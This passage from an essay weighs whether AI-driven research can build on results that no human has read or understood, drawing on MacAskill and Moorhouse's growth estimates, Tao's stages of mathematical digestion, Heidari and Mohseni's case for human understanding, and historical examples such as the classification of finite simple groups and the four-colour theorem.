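If new ideas are combinations of old ones, specialisation makes them harder to find, because specialists who each know only one of the old ideas have to talk to each other to combine them. An AI system that had read the whole literature could combine them without that conversation. It could also pass on what it had learned by being copied, while every human student has to start from the beginning.

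Some early evidence suggests that AI broadens the range of work researchers draw on. According to Agrawal and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kusumegi and co-authors linked AI-assisted searching to a more diverse base of earlier work, although Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. Jones's figures don't show how much faster research would go without the burden. Teams may also have grown because equipment became more expensive or projects became larger, and a machine reader would not change either of those causes.

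### Replacing human research effort

The most ambitious version of the argument is about the amount of research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate how much extra research effort this would take, using the research equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4.

In their baseline, the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and productivity by 1.25 per cent. Making progress ten times faster at once requires research effort to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, rather than 10, because some added researchers duplicate one another's work. Effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 to keep up with the fishing-out effect, which means it multiplies by about 29 over ten years. Multiplying the two factors gives roughly 620, so fitting a century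 of progress into a decade takes about 600 times as much research effort.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then estimate how fast the supply of AI researchers is growing. In late 2022, a million tokens (word fragments) from a leading language model cost $20. Less than three years later, a million tokens from a better model cost about $0.04, so the price of a given level of ability fell roughly tenfold each year. The computing power available for running models grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a "population" of AI researchers that grows 25-fold each year.

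This growth matters only once AI systems can do almost all the thinking that research requires, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely within two decades. Their conservative scenario assumes that research effort then grows much more slowly, by a factor of 5 a year. Even so, it would increase about ten-million-fold in ten years, which their equation converts to more than 300 years of progress. One trend they cite has since sped up. They reported that the length of the machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 METR, which measures this, estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

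This calculation treats AI systems as additional researchers and adds every result they find to the stock, whether or not a person has read it. It therefore assumes that research can build on unread results, which those who expect a stall deny. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognize that people would struggle to keep up, and compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century at its ordinary pace while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They worry mainly about the decisions people would have to make, but scientists who wanted to read each result before anyone built on it would have the same problem.

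In online debates about AI risk, some people centre their argument on this waiting time. A machine that meets a problem, works out what it needs to learn, designs a way to learn it and applies the answer can begin the next round immediately. If it has to wait for a person to understand the finding and decide where to go next, research proceeds at human speed. Suppose each round takes the machine one day and the person nine, so that they complete about 36 rounds a year. If the machine becomes ten times faster, they complete about 40. If the faster machine no longer has to wait, it completes 3,650. Some people who make this argument doubt that language models can manage such a loop. They suspect that choosing which outputs to pursue is the difficult part, and that without a person to do it, most of the 3,650 rounds would be wasted.

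### The limits that MacAskill and Moorhouse accept

Research also involves equipment, physical work and waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that adding researchers can't make a drug trial run much faster, and that extra thinking helps less when laboratories are scarce. But they argue that total progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics stalled. They also expect a surplus of AI researchers to make better use of the available equipment, for example by devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to designing an experiment.

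To estimate the effect of physical limits, they split research effort into a cognitive part, weighted 0.7, and a physical part, weighted 0.3. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, the initial jump in thinking must be about 3.7 times larger to compensate, and its later growth about 43 per cent faster. They allow for this generously by raising the required increase from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, still far below ten million. But their equation assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, which a sceptic would dispute.

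In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher possibility, for which they thank Phil Trammell. AI researchers might first finish all the work they can do in parallel, then mostly wait for experiments that must be run in sequence. Progress would then rise only with the logarithm of research effort. In their usual equation, a ten-million-fold increase in effort would at first speed up progress by a factor of nearly 180,000. In the logarithmic version, it raises productivity growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, a factor of 13. That is still above the tenfold target, but it leaves out the fishing-out effect, and they admit that "the case no longer seems clear". Whether AI could deliver a century of progress in a decade therefore depends heavily on how much research can be done in parallel, which nobody has measured for a workforce of that size.

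### Zeilberger and proofs without readers

In mathematics, which needs no laboratory, Doron Zeilberger has argued for decades that proofs written for human readers are a passing stage. He lists his computer, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, as a co-author on his papers, and he accuses colleagues who prefer pencil-and-paper proofs of "human-centric bigotry".

His own research gives an example of a proof without a reader. Around 1990 he and Herbert Wilf developed a method for computers to prove a large class of identities about sums. A very simple example is that the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle add up to 2^n. People usually explain this by counting. The entry in position k of the row, C(n,k), is the number of ways to choose k objects out of n. Each object is either in or out, so there are 2^n choices in total.

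The computer produces a short formula instead, which Wilf and Zeilberger call a certificate:

R(n,k) = k / (2(k − n − 1))

To use it, let F(n,k) be C(n,k) divided by 2^n, and let G(n,k) be R(n,k) times F(n,k). Routine algebra then gives

F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k)

When we sum this equation over all k, the terms on the right cancel, so the total of F is the same in row n+1 as in row n. The total is 1 in row 0, so it is 1 in every row, which proves the identity. A computer can find and check the certificate without using the idea of choosing objects, and another program can use the identity immediately. For more complicated sums, mathematicians may have the certificate but no explanation like the counting one.

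Zeilberger went further in his 1993 essay *Theorems for a Price*. He expected that computers would be able to prove so many theorems that people would not pay for complete proofs when near-certainty was much cheaper. He imagined a future paper announcing that Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers was true with probability above 0.99999 and that settling it completely would cost $10 billion.

Near-certain results are a weak foundation when a theory depends on many of them. If a theory relied on 100,000 independent results, each with a 0.99999 probability of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 37 per cent. Complete proofs matter more in a literature without human readers than in the one Zeilberger knew, and formal verification may now make them practical to produce. The Wilf–Zeilberger method supports only part of his claim. It shows that a machine can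 prove and reuse an identity that nobody understands, but two people who understood sums very well invented the method.

### How the bottleneck moves

Economists who divide research into stages doubt that AI will speed up all of them equally. *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) models a search for useful combinations, such as new molecules, in which AI predicts the most promising ones and human scientists test them. The record of past successes and failures improves the next round of predictions, which supports the case for machines building on machine results, because a program has to process that record but no scientist has to read it. Testing still costs money, and expensive later stages reduce the value of better predictions. A later version of this work, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2024), warns that the gains from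 AI may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity.

The 2026 model by Agrawal and colleagues multiplies the productivities of its four stages, so doubling any one of them doubles the total, however weak the others are. A weak stage lowers output but doesn't cap it, because the model assumes the team has enough scientists to run every test it needs. Agrawal and colleagues describe bottlenecks mainly when discussing particular fields, where laboratories and trials are limited.

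A hypothetical laboratory with fixed capacity looks for molecules that bind to harmful proteins. Each year it has 20 such proteins to work on, needs one molecule for each, and can run 150 tests.

| Situation | Molecules proposed | Tests possible | Tests that succeed | Binding molecules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 150 | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| AI proposes more molecules | 10,000 | 150 | 1 in 50 | 3 |
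| AI also chooses them better | 10,000 | 150 | 1 in 10 | 15 |
| The laboratory also doubles its tests | 10,000 | 300 | 1 in 10 | 20 |

A hundredfold increase in proposals raises output by only half, because the laboratory runs out of tests. Better choices of what to test help much more, since each test is then more likely to succeed. When the laboratory doubles its capacity, it could find 30 molecules, but it has only 20 proteins to work on, so it is now short of questions rather than tests.

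Something similar may have happened after AlphaFold made protein structures easy to predict. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, who found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists to validate and interpret the predictions. Fletcher, writing as a user of AI in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)*, similarly reports that it moved every project forward one step and added a new bottleneck.

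Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three quantities that determine how far AI can accelerate a field: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, or how much the fast stages depend on the slow ones. Charles Jones, who devised the research equation, has recently studied economies with strong bottlenecks. Cognitive work makes up about a third of economic output, and he calculates that even unlimited automation of all of it would raise output by only 50 per cent. In a model he built with Christopher Tonetti, automation raises output 4 per cent above its ordinary path after 20 years and 19 per cent above it after 40.

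These figures cover the whole economy, so they don't directly contradict a rapid advance in one science. MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that mathematics need not wait for drug trials, but new drugs must, and so must any research that builds on the trial results.

Human reading could be the same kind of bottleneck, but only if some stage of research requires it. In the laboratory example, the numbers would stay the same if people read nothing, provided that machines could choose the proteins and interpret the tests. If one of those steps does need a person who understands the earlier results, each improvement elsewhere makes that person's time scarcer.

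### Cheap checks and slow experiments

A community of AI systems that learned only from one another's papers might drift into error with nothing to correct it. This danger is greater when results are harder to check. In formal fields, machines can run a proof checker after every step, and it applies the same standard to human and machine proofs. Much machine learning research is nearly as easy to check, because a new method is a program that researchers can run at once. Agrawal and colleagues speak of thousands of experiments a day. In such work, AI systems can correct one another without human readers, although they may still spend time on correct but useless results.

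Experimental fields are different because the correction has to come from outside the computer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that good simulations could often replace physical experiments, including in materials science. Agrawal and colleagues describe a case that shows the risk of relying on this too soon, because the simulations did not settle whether the proposed materials would work. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that screens porous materials for their ability to capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics found problems with how well the proposed materials would bind the gas, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". One of the scientists replied that they had set out to try new techniques and had never claimed to have conclusively identified new materials.

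A physical test can also check a result without a human reader. A robotic laboratory that measures how much gas a material absorbs can send the number to an AI system as easily as to a chemist. But the recipient has to notice when the number comes from a faulty instrument or a contaminated sample. Agrawal and colleagues think this will remain a job for human specialists, while their opponents expect machines to learn it from enough failed measurements. Machines would learn it more slowly than they learn to write proofs, because each failure uses up materials and time. In medicine, failures can also harm patients, and having machines read the results doesn't shorten a trial that must follow people for five years.

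## The case that results continue while human understanding falls behind

In June 2000 *Nature* published a very short story by Ted Chiang, which he later renamed "The Evolution of Human Science". It is set in a future where genetically modified "metahumans" are so intelligent that ordinary scientists can no longer discover anything fundamentally new. The human scientists turn instead to "hermeneutics", or interpretation. As 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) recounts, they try to work out what the metahumans are doing by reverse-engineering their devices and observing their experiments.

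Science in the story has not stalled, because the metahumans keep making discoveries, but ordinary people no longer take part in it. Those who expect AI to have a similar effect agree with one side that machines can build on results no human has read, and with the other that people learn slowly and have limited time.

Suppose that in the earlier invented field, which starts with 100 understood results, machines can build on every verified result while people absorb 20 a year. After ten years the field has 3,600 results, and people understand 300 of them, about 8 per cent. After fifty years people understand 1,100 results, eleven times as many as at the start, but that is less than 2 per cent of the field's 67,600.

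Human understanding would stop growing only if people also lost some of it. Experts retire, and their students have to learn everything again. If people come to understand 20 new results each year but forget 5 per cent of those already understood, the gains and losses balance at 400 results, however many the machines add.

### Using results that nobody can interpret

Chess is a partial precedent for results continuing while human understanding falls behind. In the 2026 essay *The Legibility Problem*, Carter recalls that people could still help chess computers after one beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. By 2017 the program AlphaZero had taught itself chess in under four hours, and from then on a human partner added nothing. Yet the best human players are now stronger than any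 earlier generation, partly because they study the programs' moves. They understand more about chess than their predecessors did, even though the programs have moved further ahead of them.

Carter, a computational biologist, thinks science is approaching its own brief period of mixed teams. He worries about what comes next, when AI systems may express their findings in concepts that don't correspond to human ones. He mentions Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, as an early sign, because some agents there stopped using English. This is weak evidence, and Carter himself says Moltbook is much closer to "AI slop" than to AI science.

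Carter's main claim is that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". If interpreting a discovery means knowing why it works, his own example, metformin, counts against him. Millions of people have taken this diabetes drug over more than 70 years, and scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Carter points out that metformin emerged from a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine to animal studies and clinical trials. But doctors could rely in the same way on a trial of a molecule discovered by a machine.

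The claim is more plausible if it means that somebody must know what a discovery is and what it is for. A hospital can test a given molecule, at a given dose, for a given disease, without knowing the mechanism. But it can't use a result expressed in terms that no doctor or regulator recognises, or a useful molecule that nobody has noticed among ten million others. Carter calls such discoveries "stranded". If many discoveries are stranded, the number of verified results will keep growing while applications slow down.

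Carter does not want to slow research. He proposes new places to store AI findings, AI systems that specialise in explaining rather than discovering, and a "translation layer" between human and machine science. Good translation could keep many findings from being stranded, but it would not necessarily restore understanding, because a hospital could follow a machine's exact instructions for using a molecule without anyone learning why it works.

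Some physicists would accept results that they can check but don't fully understand. David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow interviewed by Malone in *AI's black box problem*, considers reproducing a result more important than interpreting the model behind it. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel told her that people could check even a fully autonomous AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions.

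### From proof to textbook

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on the mathematician Terence Tao's lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, describes in more detail where unread results would pile up. Tao asks readers to assume that AI will soon manage a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, then asks what mathematicians want from solving problems. The goal can't simply be as many solutions as possible, because many claimed solutions are wrong. Checking removes the errors but may leave correct proofs that nobody can explain. Tao eventually arrives at five stages, which form three main parts: generation, verification and "digestion", his term for everything after verification.

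| Stage | What happens | What Tao expects of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A person or machine finds a proof | Already faster in many cases, and speeding up |
| Verification | A person or proof checker confirms the proof | Also speeding up, as AI translates proofs into languages such as Lean |
| Exposition | An author explains the proof to other mathematicians | Mixed results so far, but considerable improvement |
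| Publication | Referees and editors accept the result, and others start to use it | Useful filters, but no replacement for human referees |
| Canonicalization | Textbooks absorb the result in its natural generality, with the right proof instead of the first one | Less help than at any other stage |

AI speeds up the early stages most, so proofs pile up waiting for the later ones. Tao calls this a change from proof scarcity to proof abundance. An online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some of the people who submitted these proofs say they are not qualified to check them.

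Tao warns that smoother writing could make proofs harder to learn from. In a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled and where the reader should slow down. AI may remove these signs. Tao learned how Jean Bourgain thought by working through Bourgain's difficult papers. But an AI system could presumably learn to point out the difficult steps, so the shortage of referees seems harder to fix.

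Tao thinks many applications also have to wait until people have digested the results. The Simons Foundation's report on his lecture, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), quotes him as saying that engineers and physicists want textbooks and will not dig through the latest journal papers. He adds that AI systems owe their mathematical success to the same textbooks. If AI continued to need new textbooks and people failed to digest new results, verified results would eventually slow too, and science would stall.

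Tao's evidence comes from a time when people were the only readers. The railway's engineers needed no textbook on theorem B because they received C as a working method. AI systems can train on checked proofs as well as on textbooks. But a better definition or a more general theorem might help a machine as much as it helps a student, in which case machines would have to digest some results themselves.

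All five stages begin after somebody has found a problem worth solving. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) uses Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation to illustrate this earlier step. Turing first had to notice that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. If machines can't make that kind of observation, the flow of new results still depends on people who understand enough to make it.

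Tao proposes that mathematicians should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even if it had been formally verified. This rule could keep unexplained results out of journals, but it would not stop a machine from using them to derive further results.

### Reasons to understand when AI is better at science

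Carter and Tao both argue partly from usefulness, since they expect people to get less out of results they cannot digest. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), computer scientist Hoda Heidari and philosopher Aydin Mohseni, both at Carnegie Mellon University, ask whether humans would still have a reason to do science if AI did it better. They assume that AI does the central work of science more accurately, more efficiently and with less bias than people do, but they leave open whether it shares human values. Better models cannot refute their argument, because they already assume that AI is better at science.

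Like Deutsch, Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle, but theirs supplies vaccines and proofs as well as predictions, so nobody gets stuck for lack of a design. They would use its answers, but they object that nobody in such a world could explain why the vaccines work, or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

They hold that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding", in the service of human ends and values. The understanding is collective because it can be spread among many people, none of whom grasps everything. It is durable if each generation passes on the ability to understand as well as the results. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish three dimensions of it:

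- Comprehension means that people can explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limits.
- Critical assessment means that they can challenge the claim and reject it if necessary.
- Capability retention means that the community can still do the work without relying wholly on a particular AI system.

A mathematician who reads a clear AI account of B may understand it but be unable to find a flaw in it or prove a similar theorem alone. Heidari and Mohseni therefore expect heavy reliance on AI to damage people's ability to assess results critically and retain their skills more readily than it damages their comprehension.

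They give three reasons for caring about human understanding. Understanding is valuable in itself. It also helps people notice and correct failures, including failures of the AI systems they depend on. Finally, a society can't govern itself if it can't contest what it relies on.

From this they derive a two-part test that a task must pass before researchers may delegate it to AI. First, the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the results independently, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable humans must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for people.

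Whether AI should do the work depends on the task. Using AI to screen thousands of papers for a systematic review is acceptable, because the understanding comes mainly from the synthesis that follows. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people she studies is the method, so replacing her with AI would change the research itself. Students should do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent.

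Nobody can tell whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or accepted the one the AI recommended. Heidari and Mohseni therefore ask for a named person who is responsible for each choice and can defend it without help. They disclose that the wording of their test and of their definition of understanding began as suggestions from the AI model Claude. By their own standard, this is acceptable if they can defend the wording themselves.

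### Rules for results that people do not yet understand

The test applies to researchers who choose to follow it, and it cannot stop results from arriving faster than people can examine them. Heidari and Mohseni therefore separate verified findings from understood ones, which people must also be able to explain, defend and contest. They count a new verified finding as "potential progress" until people understand it, and they treat the machine-checked proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 in this way. They propose four rules for managing the gap, which would apply to the railway example as follows:

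- **Labelling:** The paper that reports B states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence:** The paper that derives C from B says that it relies on a result nobody understands.
- **Building understanding:** Funders pay for the work of explaining B, and institutions credit it as research in its own right.
- **Priority:** People first try to understand findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings on which many others depend, and findings that bear on human choices about what matters.

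None of these rules prevents anyone from using C. Doctors could prescribe a drug that had passed its trials while researchers worked out its mechanism, as they already do with lithium. If the stakes were exceptional and speed were essential, researchers could even leave the whole investigation and its interpretation to AI. Heidari and Mohseni would require that this be decided democratically and disclosed publicly, and that understanding the results be made a priority later.

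The dependence rule could soon lose its value as a warning. Suppose that people do not understand one result in ten, and that each new paper relies on five earlier results picked at random. About 41 per cent of new papers would then rely directly on at least one result that nobody understands. If each of those five results relies on five more, about 96 per cent of new papers would rely on such a result either directly or through one of the five. Almost every paper would therefore carry the warning if it covered indirect reliance. A count of how many later results depend on B would be more informative, and the priority rule already requires something similar.

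### Trusting experts and trusting machines

The philosopher Ortmann argues that scientists have always relied on work they do not understand, so relying on AI requires only that its reliability is well established. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a biologist trusts a statistician, somebody in the community understands the method, and others can question that person and hold them responsible. If no human understands an AI system's result, the community has no such person.

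This answer works well against a system that can't explain its results, but less well against one that can. An engineer who could ask an AI system why B fails for freight trains and follow the answer would be in much the same position as the biologist who calls a statistician. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help. Yet they give the same label to a result that any specialist could learn in a week and one that nobody could learn in a lifetime. They also concede that reliability may be enough for knowledge, so their answer does not show that research would slow down.

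Another objection is that AI systems able to explain and criticise claims could belong to the scientific community, which would make their understanding part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni do not rule out membership, since communities have changed their membership rules before. But they say that AI systems currently stake no reputation on their claims and cannot be sanctioned as members are. Even if AI systems became full members, their understanding would not be human understanding, and Heidari and Mohseni hold that understanding serves human ends only when humans have it.

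As it stands, this argument comes close to settling the question by definition. A patient recovers whether or not a human understands the drug, so a machine's understanding can serve some human ends. Heidari and Mohseni therefore need their three reasons to justify the word "human", and anyone who doubts that understanding is valuable in itself has only the other two.

One of these reasons is that people need a check on AI that does not depend entirely on AI. If AI is more accurate than people, such a check could take a lot of work for each error it catches. Suppose AI gets one result in 1,000 wrong, and human reviewers catch half of these errors but also object to 5 per cent of correct results. In 100,000 results, they would catch 50 errors and raise about 5,000 false alarms. That might be worth the effort for vaccines, but hardly for most lemmas. Heidari and Mohseni also admit that this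 reason would matter less if people could verify that AI systems share human aims.

Their argument from self-government is stronger. They make a comparison with elections, where even a perfect prediction of the winner could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from people deliberating and voting. But voters regularly decide matters whose technical details they could not explain. The comparison therefore supports human control over what a railway is for, but gives much less reason for anyone to understand A.

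### Whether an unread result counts as progress

If the third position is right, results will keep coming while humans understand a shrinking share of them. Whether that counts as scientific progress depends on how progress is defined. The philosopher Alexander Bird argued in 2007 that science progresses when scientific knowledge increases. Dellsén replied in *Scientific Progress* (2016) that it progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world.

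Dellsén argues from examples in which people have knowledge or understanding but not both. Suppose that inexperienced observers around New York carefully record the time and date of every seagull they see, but not where they looked or how many of them were looking. They gain a great deal of knowledge, but they can't use it to explain or predict anything, and Dellsén doesn't count this as progress. He argues that Albert Einstein did make progress in 1905, when he explained Brownian motion, the random movement of small particles in a fluid, by the motion of molecules. Einstein had poor information about the movement and physicists still disputed the molecular theory, so on Dellsén's reading he didn't know that either the information or the theory was true.

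Other philosophers reject these arguments. Park's *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?* (2017) defends Bird's account, and *Understanding and scientific progress* (2022) denies that Dellsén has separated understanding from knowledge. The seagull example is also a poor guide to a theorem like B, because the list of sightings would be useless to anyone who studied it, while B already has a use and might explain a good deal to a reader.

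Dellsén has since changed his account in a way that matters here. Dellsén, in *The Noetic Approach*, holds that science progresses when it makes information public that enables relevant members of society to understand more. He wanted to avoid rewarding secrecy, and to count the benefit to the people who use science as well as to those who produce it. Applied to B, the definitions give roughly these verdicts:

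| What happens to B | Bird | Dellsén in 2016 | Dellsén's later account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's machine proves B, and no human learns of it | No progress | No progress | No progress |
| The company publishes a clear proof that nobody reads | Doubtful | Not yet | Progress |
| The company publishes a clear statement of B with a proof that nobody could follow, and engineers use B to predict how long calculations take | Progress | Some progress | Some progress |
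| A specialist works out why B holds and publishes an explanation | Progress, if this adds knowledge | Progress | Progress |

Heidari and Mohseni write that, if progress is knowledge, each correct new result is progress. But on Bird's account of progress, knowledge requires belief as well as truth and justification, and nobody believes a theorem that nobody has heard of. Bird could perhaps still count an unread proof as progress if a community can know something that none of its members has in mind.

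Dellsén's accounts do not require anyone to understand the proof. He counts reliable prediction as partial understanding, so engineers who can use B to predict how calculations behave understand those calculations a little better. Heidari and Mohseni, who draw on his 2016 paper, set a higher standard by requiring people who can explain, defend and contest B itself.

On Dellsén's later account, even a large number of unread papers could be progress, provided each was clear enough to enable understanding. The meaning of "enable" is less obvious when there are too many papers to read. If 10,000 clear papers each take a month to understand, a field of 100 specialists needs more than eight years to get through them. The specialists could understand any one paper, but not all of them before the next 10,000 arrived.

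The definition of progress could affect which research people fund, though not how fast machines prove theorems. Dellsén points out that an account of progress gives scientists a reason to prefer some projects to others. A funder who agreed with Bird could spend its whole budget on proving and checking more theorems like B, as long as somebody took note of them. One who agreed with Heidari and Mohseni would also pay people to work out why B holds, even if B was already being used successfully.

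## Whether a checked result is enough to build on

Engineers who build C on B need B to be true, and the three positions first differ on whether they need anything more. If a reliable check can replace understanding, machines can add unread theorems to a field's foundations as fast as they can prove them. Otherwise, every unread theorem makes later work a little less safe. Long before AI, researchers relied on results they had not examined, so there is a human record to study.

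### Results that no single author could vouch for

In a 1985 article, *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig described a 99-author physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then divided up the analysis of 2.5 million photographs. No one person could have done the experiment, and many authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

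If knowing something requires having the evidence for it, none of the 99 authors knew the result their paper reported. Hardwig suggested that the group might have known it although no member did, or that a person might know something by trusting those who have the evidence. In a second article, in 1991, he added that such trust depends on believing that colleagues are honest and competent, which scientists can rarely confirm for themselves.

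Hardwig's example only partly supports building on machine results, because each number in the paper had an author who could explain it, whereas nobody can explain a proof that nobody has read. But Heidari and Mohseni concede that human understanding has gaps too, since few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on. They treat understanding as an ideal that science approaches without reaching.

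### A theorem too long to read

Mathematicians take even more on trust in the classification of finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the finite groups that don't break down into smaller ones, and they make up all other finite groups much as prime numbers make up the whole numbers. The theorem lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved it in about 500 articles, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s. The proof is an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 pages long, and probably no one has read all of it.

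Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. But one case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on an unfinished manuscript of about 800 pages. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre recalled in a 2003 interview that when he asked specialists about this, they told him it was not a gap, only something nobody had written up. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied the missing proof in 2004, in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages. In 2008, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon repaired a smaller omission caused by an old miscalculation about one of the 26 exceptions.

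Mathematicians were already building on the classification of finite simple groups before 2004. To show that all these groups have some property, they can check each family and each exception on the list without reading the proof. Every known proof of a famous conjecture by Otto Schreier depends on the list. Authors commonly state that a theorem uses the classification, so group theorists were already following something like Heidari and Mohseni's dependence rule. Some also look for proofs that avoid the classification. In 2015 László Babai used it in his analysis of a much faster method he had found for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and László Pyber soon published an analysis that didn't rely on it.

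So for two decades a large field produced theorems from a result whose proof had a gap, and almost everyone who used the result treated it as a black box. They were also lucky, since the missing case could have contained a group that nobody had listed. Closing the gap took two people who understood the methods deeply. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began a shorter proof, partly so that younger mathematicians could learn it. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. The project had reached ten volumes by 2023, and most of the experts on the original proof were by then near or past retirement. If they die before the new proof is finished, the list will be as usable as ever, but there might be nobody able to close another gap.

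### A proof by computer

By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, and a computer took about 1,200 hours to rule these out one by one. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because they could not check it by hand, but the mistakes later readers found were in the part Appel and Haken had done by hand.

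In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify Appel and Haken's proof, soon gave up, and wrote a similar one that needed only 633 arrangements. Their proof also gave a faster way to colour a map. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of regions, rather than with the fourth power as in Appel and Haken's method. For 1,000 regions, ignoring constant factors, that means a million steps instead of a trillion. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005 using the proof checker Coq.

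After 1976, anyone could cite the four colour theorem without reading its proof, but the better colouring method came from people who had reworked the proof. This is one case, but it suggests that a field may lose something by using even a correct result as a black box, because a theorem's statement conveys only part of what its proof contains.

### What happened in Italian algebraic geometry

Between about 1885 and 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and their colleagues in Italy classified algebraic surfaces, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations. They had remarkable intuition for these shapes, but they argued from typical cases and tended to pass over awkward ones.

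In 1904 Enriques announced a theorem about families of curves on a surface. Within a year, Castelnuovo and Severi used it to derive one of the central results of the subject. In 1921 Severi pointed out that Enriques's proof was faulty. The central result survived because Henri Poincaré had proved it differently in 1910, but the Italians spent years quarrelling over repairs, and no one had a sound, purely algebraic proof until Alexander Grothendieck's work around 1960. Some other claims were false. Severi held that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes (points where it pinches to a double cone), but in 1996 Wolf Barth constructed one with 65.

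Outsiders could not tell the sound theorems from the unsound ones. Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, wrote a survey of the subject in 1935 and became convinced that it needed new foundations. He, Bartel van der Waerden and André Weil supplied them over the next decade or so, and Serre and Grothendieck then rebuilt the field in far more general terms. Most of the original classification of surfaces turned out to be right.

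This history suggests that understanding doesn't reliably protect a field from error. Few people have understood surfaces better than Enriques and Severi, yet their understanding led them to true statements more reliably than to valid proofs. They lacked a way of checking their work that didn't depend on who did the checking.

### How errors add up along a chain

Simple arithmetic can illustrate roughly how much checking matters. The figures rest on three assumptions: an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another, researchers repair every error they catch, and a chain fails if any step in it is wrong.

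If 1 per cent of steps are wrong, the chance that a chain of 100 steps has no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If checking catches nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 is still wrong, and the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

| Errors that checking catches | Chain of 10 steps | Chain of 100 steps | Chain of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 37% |
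| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold improvement in checking lets a chain grow ten times longer at the same risk.

Real errors are often not independent. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) mentions that three of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release have already been retracted because of a sign error. When errors cluster like this, more chains contain no errors, but a single mistake can undermine many results at once. The arithmetic also overstates the damage in one respect, because a faulty proof can have a true conclusion, as the Italians' proofs often did.

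### A claimed proof that few people use

The abc conjecture is, roughly, that if a + b = c, where a, b and c are whole numbers with no common factor, then c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide them. For 8 + 9 = 17, that product is 2 × 3 × 17 = 102, well above 17. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed a proof in 2012, using his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT).

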